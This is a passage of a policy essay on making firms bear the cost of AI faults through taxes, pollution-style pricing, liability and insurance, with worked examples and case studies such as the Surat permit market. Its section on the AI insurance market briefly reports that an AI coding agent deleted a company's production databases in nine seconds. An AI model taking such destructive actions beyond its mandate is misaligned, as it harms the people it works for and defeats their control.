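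Many of the AI taxes proposed in 2026 have little to do with correcting harm. The three reasons below for taxing AI, for example, do not depend on how many faults escape. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, warn that AI may gradually erode the two main things governments tax, labour income and human consumption. Irwin and colleagues propose their token tax for a similar reason. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI*, find that governments should start taxing AI when people in cognitive jobs begin to consider switching to manual ones.

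The design of a tax depends on its purpose, because a tax meant to raise money works best when people barely react to it, while a corrective tax works only if they do. In the worked example, a charge of $200 per escaped fault would raise the most money, $4 per output, but firms would check only 60% of their work. The correct charge of $300 would raise $3 per output.

Who should pay also depends on the tax's purpose. *The future of tax policy* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) recommends distinguishing AI services sold to final users from productive investment. Irwin and colleagues would likewise exempt AI that businesses use to make other products, to avoid discouraging investment. This exemption makes sense for raising revenue, but a payroll vendor using AI to write code would pay nothing, so the tax would not affect how well it checked that code.

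Faivre and Cen identify paying for oversight as a purpose between the two. They report that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation received up to $10 million for fiscal year 2026. Even a tax that didn't change firms' behaviour could pay for sampling audits and public test methods.

### Objections about innovation and relocation

Critics say that taxing AI will slow innovation. Reason Foundation argues in *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* that the case for a compute tax rests on overconfident predictions about decades of technological change. Faivre and Cen accept that higher costs could reduce investment and productivity growth.

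The strength of this objection depends on what the government taxes. In the market with 3,000 possible outputs, the fault charge eliminates 750 sales, all worth less than the cost of checking plus the harm, so losing them is a benefit. The flat levy eliminates 1,200, including the 450 worth making, so the critics have a stronger case against taxes on tokens or compute. New products may also benefit people who don't pay for them. The example leaves out these benefits, which would justify a lower charge.

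Another concern is that firms will treat the tax as a fee for doing harm. For payroll errors, this is how the tax is supposed to work, since some faults cost more to prevent than to fix. For privacy violations and discrimination, Faivre and Cen think a price may be wrong in principle because it implies that some amount of these harms is acceptable.

Developers may also avoid a tax on training or data centres by building elsewhere, because the tax applies where the computers are. Irwin and colleagues would tax tokens where the customer is, which removes that option. A charge on faults in products sold to domestic buyers has the same advantage, if the government can collect from foreign vendors. Other governments may still object. The United States threatened retaliatory tariffs when European countries taxed digital services, many of which were American. Irwin and colleagues suggest that countries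 act in regional groups, which would be harder to pressure than a single small state.

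## What pollution pricing shows about measuring harm

Economists usually explain corrective taxes with the example of a polluting factory, and some proposals for AI, such as *AI Cap-and-Trade*, copy pollution policy directly. Governments have priced pollution for decades, so there is good evidence on how well it works and what a regulator has to measure first.

### How a pollution price works

A pollution price needs a quantity the regulator can measure, such as the kilograms of soot leaving a chimney. It also needs a charge for each unit and a penalty that makes hiding pollution more expensive than paying for it.

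With a pollution tax, the government sets a charge per unit of emissions, ideally equal to the harm that one more unit does, and firms decide how much to emit. With tradable permits, the government caps total emissions and issues permits that add up to the cap, and trading sets the price. Firms that can cut pollution cheaply do so and sell their spare permits to firms that can't.

Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2025), in *Can Pollution Markets Work in Developing Countries?*, illustrate emissions trading with two real factories in the Indian city of Surat, which they call Surat Polyfilm and Mahadev Textiles. Suppose a rule limited each factory to 1,090 kilograms of particles a month. Removing the last kilogram would cost Surat Polyfilm about 6 rupees and Mahadev Textiles about 14. At a permit price of 11.25 rupees, Surat Polyfilm would cut its emissions to 366 kilograms and sell 724 permits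 to Mahadev Textiles, which would emit 1,814 kilograms. Total emissions would stay the same, while Surat Polyfilm would gain 2,533 rupees and Mahadev Textiles 1,279. The trade does not increase the harm to neighbours as long as a kilogram from either factory is about equally harmful to them.

### Sulphur dioxide from American power stations

In the 1980s, coal-fired power stations were the main American source of sulphur dioxide, a gas that causes acid rain. A 1990 law created a permit market to cut national emissions by 10 million tons a year from their 1980 level. *The SO2 Allowance Trading System* (Schmalensee and Stavins, 2012) describes how the market opened in 1995 with the 263 most polluting generating units. From 2000, a cap of 8.95 million tons covered about 3,200 units, nearly every fossil-fuelled one in the continental United States. Power companies received permits free and could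 save unused ones for later years.

Monitors recorded emissions continuously, and companies paid a $2,000 fine for every ton they emitted without a permit. Compliance was nearly 100%. Power stations emitted 36% less sulphur dioxide in 2004 than in 1990, although they generated 25% more electricity from coal. By 2010 their emissions had fallen to 5.1 million tons, far below the cap.

Estimates of the savings range from 15% to 90% of what conventional rules would have cost, because researchers compared the market with different hypothetical rules and over different periods. Costs were also low partly by luck. The government had stopped setting rail freight rates years earlier, which made it much cheaper to bring low-sulphur coal from Wyoming and Montana to power stations in the east. Some companies would probably have switched to this coal without a permit market, so the market probably didn't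 cause the whole 36%.

The acid rain resulted largely from an earlier attempt to measure pollution. Standards from the 1970s limited the concentration of sulphur dioxide in the air around a power station. Power companies responded by building more than 400 tall chimneys, many over 500 feet high. Local readings improved, but the sulphur came down as acid rain tens or hundreds of miles away. A payroll vendor charged only for traceable faults would have a similar reason to neglect untraceable ones.

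### The trial in Surat

The trial in Surat had a comparison group, which the American market lacked because it covered nearly every power station. Surat has about 7 million people and hundreds of factories, mostly in textiles, that burn coal or other solid fuel. Before the trial, state inspectors visited occasionally, took a half-hour sample at the chimney and compared the concentration of particles with a legal limit. Nearly every factory had installed filtering equipment, as the law required, but about 30% were still over the limit.

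Greenstone and colleagues designed a permit market with the state's pollution regulator. The regulator ordered all the factories in the trial to install monitors that continuously record the total weight of particles each factory emits. A random draw then put 162 factories in the market and left 156 under the old rules. The market ran for ten periods of four to six weeks between September 2019 and April 2021, with a long break during the pandemic.

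Each factory in the market had to pay a deposit, usually 200,000 rupees (a little under $3,000). If it ended a period without enough permits, it lost twice the maximum permit price for every kilogram it was short. The regulator penalised two factories after the first period. One of them hadn't paid its deposit, so it had to close for two weeks and pay a penalty of more than ten times what the missing permits would have cost.

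Factories in the market held enough permits 99% of the time, whereas only 66% of them had met the old limit before the trial. They emitted 20–30% less than factories under the old rules, depending on how the researchers filled gaps in the monitoring data. Greenstone and colleagues also used 8,433 permit bids to estimate each factory's cost of cutting emissions. They found that reaching the same total emissions cost 11% less under the market than under the old rules.

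The monitors alone can't explain the improvement, because both groups had them. An earlier randomised trial had also found that installing monitors had no effect on emissions. Under the old rules, only a sample taken in person could justify a penalty, so a factory risked little if its monitor recorded a violation.

Monitors still accounted for most of the cost. Greenstone and colleagues estimate what would happen if the market covered all 906 factories in Surat that burn solid fuel. The table shows costs per factory per year.

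| Cut in emissions | Monitoring | Change in the cost of cutting pollution | Health benefit per $1 of total cost, lowest estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $5,000 | −$1,242 | $10 |
| 30% | $5,000 | −$648 | $26 |
| 50% | $5,000 | +$77 | $38 |

The factories' savings don't cover the cost of the monitors in any row. The market is worthwhile because cleaner air lengthens people's lives. If measuring AI faults turns out to be as expensive, relative to preventing them, as measuring pollution is, a price on faults will make sense only where the faults do a lot of harm.

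The trial is limited as evidence for pricing because the market differed from the old rules in several ways besides trading. It measured total weight instead of concentration, imposed fines by a fixed formula, and had a cap that turned out to be stricter than the old limits. The trial therefore can't show how much of the 20–30% cut came from trading, or whether automatic fines under the old limits would have achieved nearly as much. The researchers also helped write the market's rules and sat on the committee that oversaw it, so they weren't entirely detached observers.

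### Monitors that run one day in six

The monitors in Surat ran all the time, but many air monitors in American cities don't, because collecting and weighing the filters is expensive. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has let many sites sample only every sixth day, on dates it publishes before the year begins. The EPA estimated in 1993 that this cost about $21,000 per site per year, compared with $41,000 for sampling every day.

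*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite images to compare monitored days with the other five days of the six-day monitoring cycle, at 1,193 sites in 563 counties from 2001 to 2013. The air around the sites contained 1.6% less particle pollution on monitored days, about the same as the difference between weekends and weekdays. Weather and traffic don't follow a six-day cycle, so this gap is hard to explain by anything except the monitoring schedule.

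Zou found no gap around sites that sampled every day, or around more than 800 monitors for pollutants without a legal limit. When 490 of the sites that sampled only on some days closed, the gap in those places disappeared because pollution rose on what had been the monitored days. This suggests that people had been cutting back on those days instead of moving their pollution to others.

The gap rose to more than 7% when a county's pollution in the previous month had been above the annual standard of 15 micrograms per cubic metre, and was close to zero when the air had recently been clean. If ground-level pollution differed by as much as the satellite readings, a county with a recorded average of exactly 15 after a month above the standard would actually have averaged almost 16.

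Zou thinks local governments may have coordinated some of the cutbacks. They see the readings, and a county that fails the standard faces stricter rules for its factories and can eventually lose federal money for roads. Cities were 10% more likely to issue a public air-quality warning, which asks people to drive less, on a monitored day. The extra warnings make up only about 100 of the 6,232 in his data, so they can't be the whole explanation. The gaps also tended to be large in counties with many wood-products factories, which usually run well below capacity and can easily postpone a day's work.

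Zou doubts that a random schedule, the obvious solution, would stay secret from local polluters. More frequent sampling seems to help. At sites that sampled every third day, the gap was less than 0.3% and not statistically significant.

Even continuous monitoring can fail if the people it checks can switch off the monitor. Mu, Rubin and Zou, in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested whether more than 1,300 American monitors shut down when local governments were forecasting bad air. One monitor in Jersey City collected a third fewer samples on days with pollution alerts, and 14 metropolitan areas had clusters of monitors with similar patterns. The regulator in Surat dealt with this problem by assuming high emissions when a factory's monitor sent no data, and raising the assumed figure as more data went missing. This encouraged factories to keep their monitors running,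 but it could also penalize factories that had done nothing wrong. After the pandemic break, the assumed emissions would have put 37 factories in violation, and the regulator had to give extra permits to those that had simply been closed.

An auditor of AI work has one advantage over these regulators, because a vendor can store its code for later inspection, while polluted air disperses. If the law required vendors to store their outputs, an auditor could choose a random sample after the work was done, when the vendor could no longer take more care over it. A vendor could still delete or alter its records, so missing records would have to count against it, as they did in Surat. Stored outputs help less with safety tests done before a model is released, because the developer knows when the test is coming and often what is in it.

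### Prices far below the harm

Corrective taxes are supposed to equal the external harm, but real pollution prices are often far from it. In Surat, pollution permits sold for 5 to 16 rupees (roughly 7 to 22 US cents) per kilogram. On the lowest health estimate, cutting emissions by 30% across the city's 906 factories would be worth about $100 million a year. If those factories pollute as much on average as the ones in the trial did under the old rules, each kilogram does about $20 of harm, and the permit price was about 1% of that or less.

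The sulphur dioxide market had a similar gap. Schmalensee and Stavins cite estimates of $59–116 billion a year for its benefits and $0.5–2 billion for its costs. If the market achieved the full cut of 10 million tons, each ton removed was worth roughly $6,000 to $12,000 and cost $50 to $200 to remove. Even the fine for emitting a ton without a permit was well below the harm that ton caused. Congress had no credible estimate of the benefits when it chose the target. It based the target largely on where further cuts seemed likely to become expensive.

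The world's 87 carbon pricing policies cover just over 29% of greenhouse gas emissions, according to the World Bank's *Direct carbon pricing covers nearly one third of global emissions* (2026). The average price is nearly $21 per ton, double what it was a decade ago. The highest regional average is $68, in Europe and Central Asia, according to H2 Bulletin's *Global carbon pricing revenues top US$107bn as ETS markets strengthen*. The World Bank cautions that prices in different places are not directly comparable, partly because some governments compensate the firms that pay them. But a ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from. If $68 is close to the cost of that damage, the average price is less than a third of what it should be. Including the more than 70% of emissions that have no direct price, the average falls to about $6 per ton.

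Pollution prices can also disappear. Canada abolished its federal fuel charge in April 2025, the main reason global carbon tax revenue fell by 20% that year. Court decisions and new regulations led to the virtual collapse of the sulphur dioxide market. A firm deciding whether to invest in years of better checking would have to consider the chance that a tax on AI faults would disappear too.

The emissions cuts show that a low price is still much better than none. In the worked example with AI outputs, a charge of half the right amount removed three-quarters of the waste. But that charge applied to the right quantity, and faults are much harder to count than tons of emissions.

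### How AI faults differ from tons

A ton of sulphur dioxide is chemically the same whoever emits it, and two tons do roughly twice the harm of one. But tons only approximate harm, because a ton does more damage upwind of a large city. Schmalensee and Stavins cite research suggesting that a market that accounted for location might have done more good. Surat's permits treat particles of all sizes alike, although the estimated health benefits come from reducing the finest ones. Some cheap filters remove 60–90% of all particles by weight but no more than 40% of the fine ones, so a factory could comply with its permits while doing little to improve health.

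The harm done by AI faults varies far more than this. Suppose 99 faults in 100 each do $10 of harm to outsiders and the other one, a security hole, does $29,010. The average is $300. A flat charge of $300 per fault would lead the vendor to spend up to $300 to prevent any fault, whether it does $10 of harm or $29,010. The government could set a different charge for each type of fault, much as climate policy converts other gases into equivalent tons of carbon dioxide. But those conversions are based on physics, and a list of charges for faults would need records of how much harm each type had done.

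The harm may not be proportional to the number of flawed products either. If a thousand vendors use the same AI model and it puts the same security hole in all their products, an attacker who finds the hole can exploit all of them at once. The total loss could be much more than a thousand times the loss from a single break-in, because there would be too few experts to repair everything quickly. It could also be much less, if someone found the hole before an attacker did and every vendor fixed it the same day.

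Satellites also record smoke, so Zou could compare the official readings with images taken years earlier for other purposes. A security hole leaves no such record, and the vendor, its customers and the attackers may all be unaware of it. Counting such faults requires looking for them, which is verification. Monitoring smoke does none of the work of removing it, but for AI, measuring the harm and preventing it are largely the same work. A regulator that wanted a complete count would therefore have to pay for the checking that the market failed to buy.

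Finally, researchers can estimate the damage from a ton of pollution, although they can be badly wrong at first. Some studies from around 1990 predicted that the benefits of the sulphur dioxide market would roughly equal its costs. They focused on lakes and forests, which have recovered slowly. In later estimates, more than 95% of the benefits come from reducing the harm that fine particles do to human health, and most of the evidence for that harm arrived in the following decade. Researchers could correct the mistake because millions of people had breathed different amounts of pollution and there were records of when they died. There are no such records for an AI failure that might happen once in twenty years and do billions of dollars of damage. Any charge for that risk would be a matter of judgement, and two reasonable regulators could set charges that differ by a factor of a hundred.

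### Measuring before pricing

Despite these differences, the history of pollution markets suggests that measurement standards and tested monitors should come before the market itself. When Greenstone and colleagues proposed emissions markets to Indian regulators in 2010, India had no technical standards for continuous monitors. A national panel drafted them in 2013. The state regulator then spent years testing the monitors, while private companies learned to install and maintain them. The market opened in 2019.

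Even then, the regulator had to guess the first cap. It assumed every factory would run at full capacity and pollute up to the old limit, which gave 280 tons a month. Once it had better data from the monitors and saw how cheap the permits were, it lowered the cap in steps to 170 tons. A charge on AI faults would probably need similar corrections, so it would make sense to collect data for a year or two before setting a rate.

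A government that sets a price before it can measure the harm may end up pricing something that tracks the harm poorly. Greenstone and colleagues describe an earlier Chilean market that was meant to reduce particle pollution but regulated the capacity of factories' boilers, because monitoring was too limited to measure emissions. Factories got no credit for filtering their smoke or switching to a cleaner fuel, which ruled out the cheapest ways to cut pollution. The market eventually disbanded after natural gas prices fell and many factories switched to gas, which made boiler capacity an even less accurate measure of pollution. A tax on computing capacity has the same weakness, because it gives companies no credit for reducing harm in ways that leave their capacity unchanged.

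Catalini and colleagues want governments to require auditable records and standard incident reports to help insurers. These would be the AI equivalent of a chimney monitor. A government could eventually use them to set an evidence-based charge for faults that an auditor can count.

Records alone would probably change little. The monitors in Surat changed little until the regulator could use their readings to impose fines. A law that required records would therefore have to let regulators use them as evidence. Vendors would then have more reason to falsify the records, so the regulator would also need to inspect some of the original work.

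## Liability and compulsory insurance

A regulator can tax AI faults only if it can count them, while liability requires only that a victim can prove a case. A firm that expects to lose such cases has a reason to check its work first, and if it insures against them, its insurer may want to check the work too.

### A price set after the harm

If courts reliably made the firm in the worked example pay for the $300 of harm that each escaped fault does to others, it would check 80% of its outputs, just as it would under a $300 tax. The court bases damages on the loss that occurred, so nobody has to set the figure in advance. Victims also have a reason to look for faults, since they keep the damages. Unlike a warranty, liability can protect people who never dealt with the firm.

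The firm responds to what it expects to pay. If only one victim in three sues and wins, each fault costs the firm $200 on average, including the $100 it bears anyway, so it checks 40% of its outputs. For small losses, the share of victims who sue may be far lower.

When a developer's model and a deployer's review both fail, the law has to decide who pays. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a provider that sells other firms access to its AI. Making the provider liable gives it a reason to want its customers to invest in safety. But liability also lowers everyone's profits, which leaves less money for safety, and the provider can pass its costs on through higher access fees. Which effect is larger depends on the costs of the accidents.

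### Negligence and strict liability

Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm it causes, however careful it was. American law already applies this rule to unusually dangerous activities such as blasting with dynamite, and Weil compares developing the most advanced AI to these activities in *Your AI Breaks It?*. Under negligence, a firm pays only if it took less care than a court considers reasonable, so the court's view of reasonable checking becomes the standard.

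American judges sometimes compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would have prevented on average. A court that did this in the worked example would expect the firm to make every check that costs less than $20. The firm would then check 80% of its outputs and owe nothing for the faults that got through. Its price would leave out the harm those faults do to other people, which averages $3 per output, so the firm would sell too much. Strict liability adds that $3 to the firm's costs.

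A court also has to find out what checking took place, and approval logs and written review policies are weak evidence of it. If the court judges by normal industry practice, too little checking will look reasonable in an industry where everyone checks too little.

Strict liability avoids most of these questions but can be an expensive way to compensate people. Geistfeld, in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, points out that many victims already have health insurance or other cover. Firms would buy liability insurance for the same injuries and recover the cost through higher prices. Customers could be worse off if this duplicate insurance cost them more than the extra safety from strict liability was worth.

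### Where liability falls short

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) compares the two approaches on four points: whether firms can pay for the harm they do, whether victims will sue, whether firms or the regulator know more about the risk, and what each costs to run.

Ability to pay matters most for large, rare harms. Suppose an AI system has a one-in-10,000 chance each year of doing $1 billion of harm, so the expected cost is $100,000 a year. A firm with $50 million in assets can't lose more than that, so it expects to pay only $5,000 a year. Lawyers call such a firm judgment-proof.

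Now suppose a check costing $40,000 a year would halve the risk. It would prevent $50,000 of harm a year on average, so it is worth making, and a court would treat it as reasonable care.

| Firm's assets | Expected payment per year without the check | Most it would pay for the check under strict liability | Most it would pay under negligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $5,000 | $2,500 | $5,000 |
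| $500 million | $50,000 | $25,000 | $50,000 |
| $1 billion | $100,000 | $50,000 | $100,000 |

Negligence gives the firm a stronger incentive because the check frees it from liability altogether, whereas under strict liability the check only makes a payment less likely. A firm would buy the check under strict liability only if it had at least $800 million in assets, compared with $400 million under negligence, so the $50 million firm would not buy it under either rule. Shavell (1986) proves the general result in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that under negligence, firms start taking proper care while their assets are still smaller than the harm they could do.

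Limited assets also lead firms to take on activities they should avoid. Shavell gives the example of an electric company with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses.

A firm may also escape suit because the harm is hard to trace or because it is spread thinly over many people. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, combines this with limited assets. The firm chooses its spending on care, x, to minimise:

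x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

Here p(x) is the chance of an accident, q is the chance that someone sues afterwards, h is the harm and y is the firm's assets. The term min(h, y) is the smaller of h and y. The best choice for everyone minimises x + p(x) × h. If the $50 million firm had a 50% chance of not being sued after an accident, its expected payment would fall from $5,000 to $2,500.

Firms usually know more than regulators about their own work, which favours liability. A payroll vendor knows which parts of its program are riskiest, while a regulator might have to write a single rule for all vendors. But a regulator that collects incident reports from hundreds of firms may know more than any of them about rare failures.

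Liability can be cheaper to run than inspection, because courts deal only with harm that has happened, while inspectors also visit firms that would never have caused any. But a lawsuit can easily cost more than a small loss, in which case inspection can be cheaper.

In Shavell's 1983 model, it is usually best to combine liability with regulation. A single required level of care is too strict for firms that pose little danger and too lax for those that pose a lot. Liability leads the more dangerous firms to take more care than the minimum, so the regulator can set that minimum lower than it would under regulation alone. If firms have very few assets or are almost never sued, though, liability adds nothing to regulation.

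### Product liability for software

The European Union has made it easier to sue over faulty software. The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026) describes the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that go on sale or into service after 9 December 2026. Software counts as a product even if customers use it over the internet, and companies that provide AI systems count as manufacturers. Free and open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it commercially, but a manufacturer that builds it into a commercial product may be liable for its faults. A company that builds curl into a commercial product might therefore have a new reason to pay for checking it.

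Liability is strict, so victims have to prove a defect, damage, and a causal link between the two, but not carelessness. A court also has to decide how much safety people were entitled to expect, so the quality of a firm's checking may still matter indirectly.

The directive makes these things easier to prove. If a victim presents a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to hand over relevant evidence. WH Partners' *Defective By Design* (2026) explains that courts presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. This rewards firms that can produce good records of their checks, but a firm that expects embarrassing results may prefer not to record them.

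Manufacturers are also responsible for faults in their updates and for failing to supply necessary safety updates. A hacker's involvement doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes. This makes security holes more expensive for manufacturers, but only when the holes lead to damage the directive covers: death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data that people don't use solely for work. The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, so workers whose pay was wrong would need another legal basis for a claim. Only individuals can claim, so an employer couldn't use the directive to recover its own losses.

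Each member state must put the rules into national law. As of June 2026, only Hungary had done so and ten other countries had published drafts, according to Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*. Ireland's government said it would meet the December deadline but had not published a draft by 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Countries also have some choice over whether manufacturers can escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect when the product went on sale. That choice could matter a great deal for AI models that fail in ways their developers didn't expect.

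In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have filled some of the gaps in ordinary liability rules. Ganado Advocates' *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (2026) reports that the Commission formally withdrew it in the second half of 2025, which leaves claims outside the product rules mostly to national law. In Britain, the Law Commission is consulting until 14 January 2027 on treating software and AI as products. It expects to publish its final report in late 2027, and any resulting change in the law would come after that.

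California's proposals have moved away from liability. A 2024 bill, SB 1047, would have made some AI companies liable for harm their models caused, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In September 2025 he signed SB 53, which requires large developers to report risks and safeguards. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, note that the new law doesn't focus on liability and limits financial penalties to $1 million. The AI LEAD Act of 2025, a federal bill from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would treat AI systems as products. Without such a law, American victims mostly depend on existing state law.

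### Damages for near misses

None of these laws can make a firm pay more than it owns. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes a way around this in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. When an AI system causes minor harm in a way that could have led to a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages to cover the larger risk. The developer would then pay for that risk over time, before a catastrophe happened.

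Suppose a weakness in an AI system has a one-in-a-million chance each year of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected cost of $1 million a year. It also has a one-in-100 chance each year of causing a small incident, such as a break-in at one company. If the developer had to pay $100 million in punitive damages for each small incident, it would expect to pay $1 million a year, equal to the expected cost of the catastrophe.

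One objection is that developers would prevent the small incidents without making the catastrophe less likely. A patch that halved the number of small incidents would save this developer $500,000 a year even if it did nothing about the larger risk. Weil acknowledges this danger in the discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. He would make punitive damages depend heavily on how closely the two risks are correlated, so the damages would be small if preventing the small harm did little to prevent the large one.

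That answer would be hard for a court to apply, because the court would have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened and how a particular safety measure would change that chance. American courts also usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, so the proposal would probably require a change in the law.

The scheme also depends on near misses, and Weil concedes that it won't deter enough if the worst dangers are unlikely to produce small incidents first. In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation, he adds that liability can't easily reach a developer whose rapid progress leads rivals to take less care. He still thinks liability should be the main way to govern advanced AI. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) replies to three other scholars who would use liability mainly to fill gaps until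 regulation arrives.

A $100 million award would bankrupt the firm with $50 million in assets, so near-miss damages don't fully solve the original problem. Weil would therefore also require developers to carry insurance, and would require more coverage for models with more dangerous capabilities. He explained this in a talk at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*.

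### How an insurer becomes an inspector

The $50 million firm has little reason to buy full insurance voluntarily. Fair cover for the $1 billion harm would cost $100,000 a year, and $95,000 of that would pay for losses the firm would never bear. If the law requires full cover, the firm has to pay the whole $100,000. It will then buy the $40,000 check if the insurer can see whether the firm has made it and lowers the premium to $50,000 when it has. The firm saves $10,000 after paying for the check, so an inspection that costs less than that would still leave everyone better off.

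Steam boilers often exploded in the nineteenth century. In 1866, the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company began combining insurance with regular inspections. Its engineers could insist on repairs or refuse to cover an unsafe boiler. Each explosion they prevented saved the company a claim, which helped cover the cost of the inspections.

Fire insurers took a similar approach to electrical goods. In 1894 the engineer William Merrill founded the Chicago laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories, with insurers' support, to find out which equipment was likely to start fires. Insurers could all rely on the same tests of a product, so they didn't duplicate work as firms do when each tests in secret.

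Cyber insurance is a more recent case. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous insurers in the 2010s with helping to normalize multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login.

These examples don't prove that insurance caused the improvements. Engineers and lawmakers were also working on boiler safety, and companies had other reasons to improve their logins. An inspector can see a corroded boiler plate or a missing login step much more easily than a rare flaw in an AI model. Boilers also exploded often enough to give insurers some idea of the risk, and didn't change much between inspections.

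Insurance also requires liability, because a firm that doesn't have to compensate victims has no compensation costs to insure. In its comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), the Institute for Law & AI says that insurance alone probably won't make companies bear the costs they cause.

### How insurance can weaken care

If the insurer can't tell whether the firm made the $40,000 check, the premium is the same either way. The firm saves money by skipping the check, and because the insurer covers the whole loss, the firm no longer has even the $2,500 incentive it had without insurance. Shavell shows that compulsory full cover leads to proper care if insurers can observe care, and to no care if they can't. The tendency to take less care when someone else covers the loss is called moral hazard.

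A deductible, the part of each loss that the firm must pay, helps a little, but with a $50 million deductible the firm would have only the same weak incentive as before. Insurers can also refuse claims from firms that broke the policy's terms, but this may leave victims without compensation.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) collects cases in which insurers reduced harm and others in which they didn't. Some insurers underpriced risks to win customers, and some encouraged clients to avoid liability by ticking boxes or hiding information. Ticking boxes can reduce a firm's legal bills without catching any faults. In *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) doubt that insurers will do better with AI, based on the record of cyber insurance.

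Trout concludes that insurance is most useful for catastrophes that harm people other than customers. Customers can already punish a seller for ordinary product faults, but managers can easily ignore a disaster that probably won't happen while they are in charge. A premium makes the company pay for that risk now. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which helps insurers price AI risks, so he has an interest in the conclusion. But he also argues against a broad mandate, which would presumably bring such companies more business.

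### The AI insurance market in 2025 and 2026

Most AI cover is still "silent", meaning that ordinary business policies neither mention AI losses nor exclude them. The broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of insured AI risks are covered this way, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report.

Insurers have started to exclude claims involving AI. In January 2026 Verisk's Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American market, published optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes coverage for injuries, property damage and advertising claims involving generative AI from a company's general liability policy. National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* describes a broader exclusion from the insurer Berkley, which applies to any claim arising from anyone's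 use, deployment or development of AI.

Insurers do not necessarily use the exclusions available to them. *The coverage gap* reports that AIG told the Illinois insurance regulator it had no plans to apply its exclusions immediately. In April 2026 the law firm Jones Day wrote in *"A-Eye" On Coverage* that many existing policies still covered AI losses. The broker Marsh has told insurers that exclusions would be a "backward step" and that it will advise clients to seek cover elsewhere if insurers impose them.

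Cyber insurers, by contrast, have begun to cover AI explicitly, but often for small amounts. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026), an opinion article, gives the example of $5 million of cover that pays only $500,000 for an AI claim. It also describes how, in April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the production databases of the company PocketOS in nine seconds. Cyber policies are usually written for attacks by intruders, but the agent used valid credentials, so such a policy might not pay.

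An insurance exclusion can either increase or reduce checking. A solvent firm that loses its cover has to pay for its own faults, so it has more reason to look for them. But a small firm may go bankrupt after a serious fault, leaving its victims unpaid, and no insurer will have inspected its work beforehand.

Insurers offering new AI-specific policies often run simulations to measure a system's error rate before they agree to cover it, which the Wall Street Journal report describes as a de facto audit. Munich Re offers up to $50 million of cover for errors by AI models. That could matter to a payroll vendor, but specialist insurers put the largest AI companies' potential liabilities at tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. Those insurers sell the cover, so their estimates may be high.

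Insurers have little data on losses from AI failures. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, is seeking more than $110 million from Google over an AI search summary that described a nonexistent lawsuit against it. The engineering firm Arup lost about £20 million to criminals who used AI to impersonate colleagues on a video call. Neither case helps an insurer estimate how often a carefully checked program fails, because a court may reject Wolf River's claim and the AI in the Arup fraud worked as the criminals intended.

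Shared AI models make pricing harder still, because insurers normally rely on most of their customers not having accidents at the same time. An Aon executive told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not thousands of simultaneous claims caused by one AI provider's error.

### Compulsory cover and the uninsurable remainder

Nuclear power has a system for harms that are too large for one firm or insurer. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, American reactor operators must carry private insurance, now about $500 million per site. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the country's large reactors contribute, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. Liability is capped at that total, and Congress decides whether to provide further help.

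Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes similar rules for AI events that cause, or easily could have caused, catastrophic losses. The developer alone would be liable, regardless of fault, and the law would cap its total liability and require it to carry insurance. The cap would keep premiums affordable but still exceed what most developers could pay on their own, so victims could recover more than they would from an uninsured firm. Trout suggests that raising the cap far above about $200 billion would make developers do less without making them more careful.

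He thinks the nuclear system works partly because the insurers don't compete. A single pool, American Nuclear Insurers, provides all the cover for harm to outsiders. Its engineers inspect plants and share their recommendations. The industry's own safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, also inspects plants. When one company ignored its warnings, the institute passed them to the company's board and the government regulator, which led to the dismissal of the company's two top executives. Because every operator may have to pay for another's accident, each has a reason to want the others inspected.

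A single insurer could also solve part of the free-riding problem. Competing insurers may free-ride on each other's safety research much as vendors do. But one insurer that covered all ten vendors sharing an AI model would pay for all five worthwhile rounds of testing, because it would bear all their losses. Since its customers couldn't switch to another insurer, it could overcharge them, so Trout suggests regulating its premiums or letting developers own it jointly.

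The nuclear precedent is encouraging but hard to interpret. A powerful government regulator also inspects American reactors, so insurers don't deserve all the credit for their safety. Also, no accident has come close to the cap. Insurers paid less than $100 million after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. Critics regard the cap as a subsidy, because the public would bear any harm above it.

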